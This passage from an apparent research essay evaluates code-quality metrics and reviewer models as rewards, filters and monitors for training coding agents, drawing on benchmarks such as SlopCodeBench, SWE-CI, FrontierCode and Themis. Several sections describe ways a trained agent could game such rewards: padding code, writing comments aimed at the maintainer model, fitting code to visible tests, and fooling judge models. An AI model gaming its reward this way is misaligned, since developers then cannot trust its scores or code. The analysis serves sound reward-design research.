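| Maximum cyclomatic complexity | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion had almost no correlation with the success of the next change, and line count correlated more strongly with both outcomes than any complexity measure did. These correlations don't show that length causes failure, since programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where the requirements may also be harder. But they match the pattern from the defect studies, with agents doing the maintenance.

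An experiment with prompts comes closer to a causal test. A prompt to avoid verbose and over-engineered code lowered the erosion of GPT-5.5's programs from 0.49 to 0.21 and had nearly as large an effect on two other models. None of the three models passed more checkpoints with the prompt, and all three cost more per checkpoint. The comparison is somewhat biased against the prompt, because the baseline was each model's best run without it. The agents may also have spent the extra money on tidying up the code. Still, programs with about half the erosion were not noticeably easier to extend.

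Using later checkpoints as a reward would be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 per checkpoint, or about $8 per problem, so a group of eight solutions to one problem would cost about $66, although a developer training its own model would pay less than the list price. An agent that saw the same problems repeatedly could also learn which requirements come next and build them in from the start. On new problems, it would then add features nobody had asked for. And because the agent maintains its own code, it could adopt conventions that work for it but confuse everyone else.

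### A fixed maintainer

In *MaintainCoder*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) had various systems write solutions to Python problems, then had one model, GPT-4o-mini, adapt each solution to a changed requirement. The change could be a new feature, a different interface, a different data structure or better error handling. Because the same model adapts every solution, differences in its success should come from the code it receives.

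The table shows results for one set of competition problems. All four systems used GPT-4o-mini to write the code, and the last three organized several copies of it into a team. A higher Maintainability Index and a lower cyclomatic complexity are supposed to be better.

| System that wrote the code | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Changes completed within five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
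| GPT-4o-mini alone | 57.8 | 6.06 | 24.2% |
| AgentCoder | 62.5 | 7.28 | 18.2% |
| MapCoder | 66.1 | 7.32 | 25.0% |
| MaintainCoder | 65.8 | 2.68 | 32.6% |

AgentCoder and MapCoder scored better than the single model on the index but worse on cyclomatic complexity. A reward based on the index would have favored AgentCoder's programs over the single model's, although AgentCoder's were the hardest to change. Cyclomatic complexity is a better guide to ease of change in this table, but not on another problem set. There, asking DeepSeek-V3 to plan first lowered complexity from 7.59 to 6.06 and also lowered the share of successful changes from 59.5% to 54.5%.

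The team's own system, MaintainCoder, chooses design patterns and aims for high cohesion and low coupling before it writes any code. On the second problem set, it raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the original problems from 44% to 48%, and the maintainer's success on the changed ones from 35.5% to 50.5%. The second gain was larger, so more correct starting code probably explains only part of it. This is some of the better evidence that deliberately modular code is easier to change, at least for a weak model working on short programs. It doesn't isolate the effect of coupling or complexity, because the system changed the whole process of writing code.

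Wang and colleagues also measured the lines each change touched as a percentage of the original program. With MaintainCoder, this fell from 140% to 29%, but the number of changed lines rose from 17 to 19, which implies that its programs were roughly five times as long. Wang and colleagues defend the relative measure on the grounds that good refactoring often adds lines, but using it as a reward would encourage an agent to pad its code.

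The method would take fairly little compute to use in training, since four changes with five attempts each come to 20 short model calls per solution. The main risk is that the agent would adapt to one maintainer model and four known kinds of change, for example by filling the code with comments addressed to GPT-4o-mini. Using several maintainer models and keeping the changes secret would make this harder.

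### Replaying a project's history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its changes from real projects. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python repository, and the goal is to pass the tests of a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, an architect agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a programmer agent implements them. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later release of SWE-CI with 226 tasks.

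The main measure, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the agents' progress after each round, where progress is the share of the gap in passing tests that they have closed. Round i has a weight of γ^i, so a γ above 1 favors later rounds. Suppose one pair of agents closes 80% of the gap at once and then gets stuck, while another reaches 40%, 70% and 100% in three rounds. With equal weights, the first pair wins by 0.80 to 0.70. With γ = 2, the second pair scores

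(2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.7 + 8 × 1.0) / 14 ≈ 0.83

and wins narrowly.

Chen and colleagues argue, plausibly, that agents whose early code is easy to build on will do better in later rounds. But the target tests are fixed from the beginning, so agents never face an unexpected requirement. An agent that passed all the tests in the first round would get a perfect score however tangled its code was. Regressions, where a change breaks a test that used to pass, are more informative about maintenance. Most of the 20 models caused at least one in more than three-quarters of the tasks.

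The study also compared static scores for the agents' code and the human version. Fifteen of the 20 models usually scored better than the humans on Pylint, but all 20 usually scored worse on the Maintainability Index. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' code is superficially clean but intrinsically complex. For isolated functions, Improta's team found that models scored better than humans on the index because they wrote shorter code. Length could explain both results. Agents tend to patch existing functions instead of adding new ones, which makes those functions longer and lowers the index.

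Computing this reward would take an enormous number of tokens. The experiments used more than 10 billion, or about 5 million for each attempt at a task, so a group of eight attempts would need 40 million. The reward could also be gamed, because the programmer can read the test files and fit the code to them. And since the repositories are public, a model may remember the newer version from its training data.

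### Models as reviewers

Having a model read the code takes less compute than having one change it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept an agent's patch. It has 150 tasks from 36 projects. The maintainers wrote the grading criteria and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Tests check the patch's behavior, and other automatic checks limit which files it may touch. A language model then uses written questions to grade readability, design and adherence to the project's conventions. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total.

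In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning in the project. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainers made it an essential criterion that the whole message go through the function. Tests of current behavior can't detect the problem, and neither can cyclomatic complexity, since the code has the same branches with or without the mistake.

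Models still have room to improve on this benchmark. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on a harder second version, with 45.5%.

Most of the work comes before training. At 40 hours each, 1,000 tasks would take maintainers about 20 working years. A model could write the criteria instead, but their value comes from the maintainers' knowledge of their own projects.

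The designers tested the tasks for gaming. Each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, and wrote four more solutions to check that the scores spread out sensibly. Cognition's own agent also looked for exploits. Even so, an agent in training would try far more solutions than any author could, and training would reinforce whatever the judging model happened to score highly. Agents can also look for the answer online. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that runs flagged for unfair internet use score zero.

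Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark graded by tests. That figure covers the whole grading process, so it doesn't show how often the model's assessment of code quality matches a maintainer's.

### Learned reward models

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) measured agreement on quality more directly in *Themis*. They trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, with one program in each pair labeled as better in some respect. Their test set has about 1,500 pairs for readability and maintainability. Most come from GitHub commits in which a developer improved a file's style, and the version after the commit counts as the better one. The first two columns of results below show how often a model preferred the right program. The last column uses a different set of Python pairs, one correct and one incorrect, that include edits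 meant to fool a judge. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Readability and maintainability | Correctness | Correctness, with misleading edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Themis, 32 billion parameters | 87.6% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| Themis, 8 billion | 86.1% | 91.8% | 74.5% |
| Themis, 0.6 billion | 78.8% | 77.0% | 53.1% |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 75.1% | 87.3% | 57.7% |
| Llama Nemotron, 70 billion | 65.8% | 88.8% | 55.9% |

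The 88% agreement is impressive, but it is with developers' intentions, and a commit meant to improve code doesn't always make it easier to change. Pantiuchina's study of commits used the same kind of evidence. The Themis models also have an advantage over the rest because they were trained on pairs collected in much the same way as the test pairs, though from other repositories.

Reward models that write their score as text did much worse. One with 14 billion parameters chose the right program in only 25% of the readability pairs. Paul and colleagues attribute this to how coarse such scores are. If a reward model gives both programs four out of five, it hasn't chosen between them, and in training, a group of solutions with the same score provides no signal.

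Superficial edits work on some of these models, since Skywork and Nemotron did little better than guessing on the edited pairs. The edits don't explain the whole drop from the previous column, because the underlying programs also differ. Nobody ran the equivalent test for maintainability. I expect maintainability to be at least as easy to fake, because no test can show that a judge's opinion of it is wrong. Kadam cites evidence from other kinds of text that reward models and model judges favor longer answers, which suggests that padding and unnecessary comments would be among the first tricks an agent learned.

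A learned reward requires one pass through the reward model per solution. Masud and colleagues recommend applying such preferences only to code that already passes its tests, so that elegant code that fails its tests can't outscore a working program. This would have prevented the worst outcomes in Robeyns and Aitchison's reward. It doesn't protect the ranking among working programs, which would depend entirely on the reward model's scores.

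### A ceiling for extreme functions

The older metrics may still be useful where an agent has less to gain from them. One option is to penalize only functions far beyond normal practice, such as those with a cyclomatic complexity above 50. Very few human-written functions are that complex, but agents working on long tasks do produce them. In *SlopCodeBench*, the complexity of each program's most complex function averaged 27.5 at the first checkpoint and 69 at the last. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and reached a complexity of 92, partly because it handled each of seven options with two nearly identical branches. A shared helper would have removed much of the repetition.

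A ceiling limits the damage because an agent gains nothing by simplifying functions that are already below it. But no study has trained an agent with a ceiling alone. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, agents that received reports about functions above a limit of 6 mainly split them, and a trained agent could do the same with helpers that share hidden state. Some functions, such as parsers, are also complex for good reason. NIST's guide let programmers exceed its limit if they explained why in writing, but an agent can always produce an explanation.

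### A filter on training data

A developer could also use a metric to remove the worst-scoring programs from a model's training data. The people who wrote the programs weren't trying to lower the metric, so its usual correlation with quality should roughly hold.

Dropping the most complex programs is likely to raise average quality only slightly. Suppose simplicity and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, and the developer drops the most complex 10% of programs. The average simplicity of the rest rises by 0.195 standard deviations, but their average quality rises by only 0.2 × 0.195 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations.

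Filtering can also remove the wrong programs. A strict complexity limit would discard many parsers and network protocols and favor functions that skip their input checks. Comparing only solutions to the same task that have passed thorough tests avoids much of this. The developer should also not repeat the process many times on a model's own output, because each round of filtering and retraining favors low scores again, much as a reward would.

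### A monitor outside the reward

Metrics can also warn a developer that training has changed how an agent writes code. Suppose average complexity falls by a third while the test results stay the same. The agent may have found simpler solutions, or it may have stopped writing input checks. Someone should read a sample of the code to find out. This use requires much weaker evidence that the metric is valid than a reward does, since the metric is only used to decide where to look.

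The search experiments on JHotDraw show how this could work. While the search raised one cohesion metric, a second metric that the search did not use stopped improving at about the point where the edits became harmful. But a monitor can also miss problems: the correlations from *SlopCodeBench* suggest that code can become hard to extend even when its measured erosion stays steady. And if a developer trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best monitor score, the monitor has become a selection target. This pressure is mild compared with training, but the developer still needs another measure to check the result.

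### A difficulty weight

Shi and colleagues used the Maintainability Index to weight the reward of a model that writes tests for existing programs, so the model can't change the code that the index measures. They combined the index with a Halstead difficulty measure to give each program a score D between 0 and 1. Tests that passed received a reward based on how many branches they covered, and this reward was multiplied by 1 + D. Tests that ran but asserted the wrong result received −2 + D.

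The weight may have less effect than intended. In GRPO, all the attempts in a group test the same program, so they have the same D. If they all pass, the factor 1 + D multiplies every difference between them equally, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. The weight can matter only when some attempts pass and others don't.

The trained model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a pass rate up to 29% higher than GPT-3.5's. The whole system also rewards correct syntax and branch coverage, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the index. A developer who wants more practice on difficult programs could sample them more often. The remaining risk would then be that the index mostly identifies long programs. If the same model also wrote the programs, it could make them needlessly long to get a larger reward for testing them.

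### A test of whether a metric works as a target

The earlier proposal to train two copies of an agent, one with the metric in the reward and one without, needs a third copy to be conclusive. The third copy's reward would penalize lines of code instead of using the metric. If this copy does as well as the one trained on the metric, the metric adds nothing beyond what a line count provides. All three should start from the same model and receive the same amount of training.

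The copies also need equal test performance, or researchers will confuse maintainable code with correct code. Researchers could save each copy at several points during training and compare versions that pass the same share of hidden tests, including tests with invalid inputs. If the copy trained on the metric never reaches the others' pass rate, that counts against the metric. The maintenance comparison should use only tasks that all three copies solved, although this leaves out the hardest ones.

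Next, maintainers would make several kinds of change to the code without knowing which copy wrote it. Whoever chooses the changes should not have seen the solutions. Some maintainers should be people and the rest agents from other developers, which are less likely to share the habits of the agent that wrote the code. The main outcomes are whether each change passes its tests without breaking anything, and how much time or computation it takes.

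The sample sizes calculated earlier allow a rough cost estimate. Detecting a gain of 0.35 standard deviations takes about 130 solutions from each copy. With four changes per solution at $1.51 each, agent maintainers would cost about $2,400. Detecting a gain of 0.11 standard deviations takes about 1,400 solutions from each copy, which would cost about $25,000. If people made one change to each solution and needed an hour per change, the smaller study would take 390 hours and the larger one 4,200. Agents could therefore sensibly maintain the larger sample and people the smaller one. Repeating the training several times for each copy would probably cost more than all of this maintenance work.

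The metric may help agents but not people, in which case it could still be worth using for code that only agents will maintain. If it helps neither, or helps only at the start of training, the developer should leave it out of the reward, even if it predicts defects well in human-written code.
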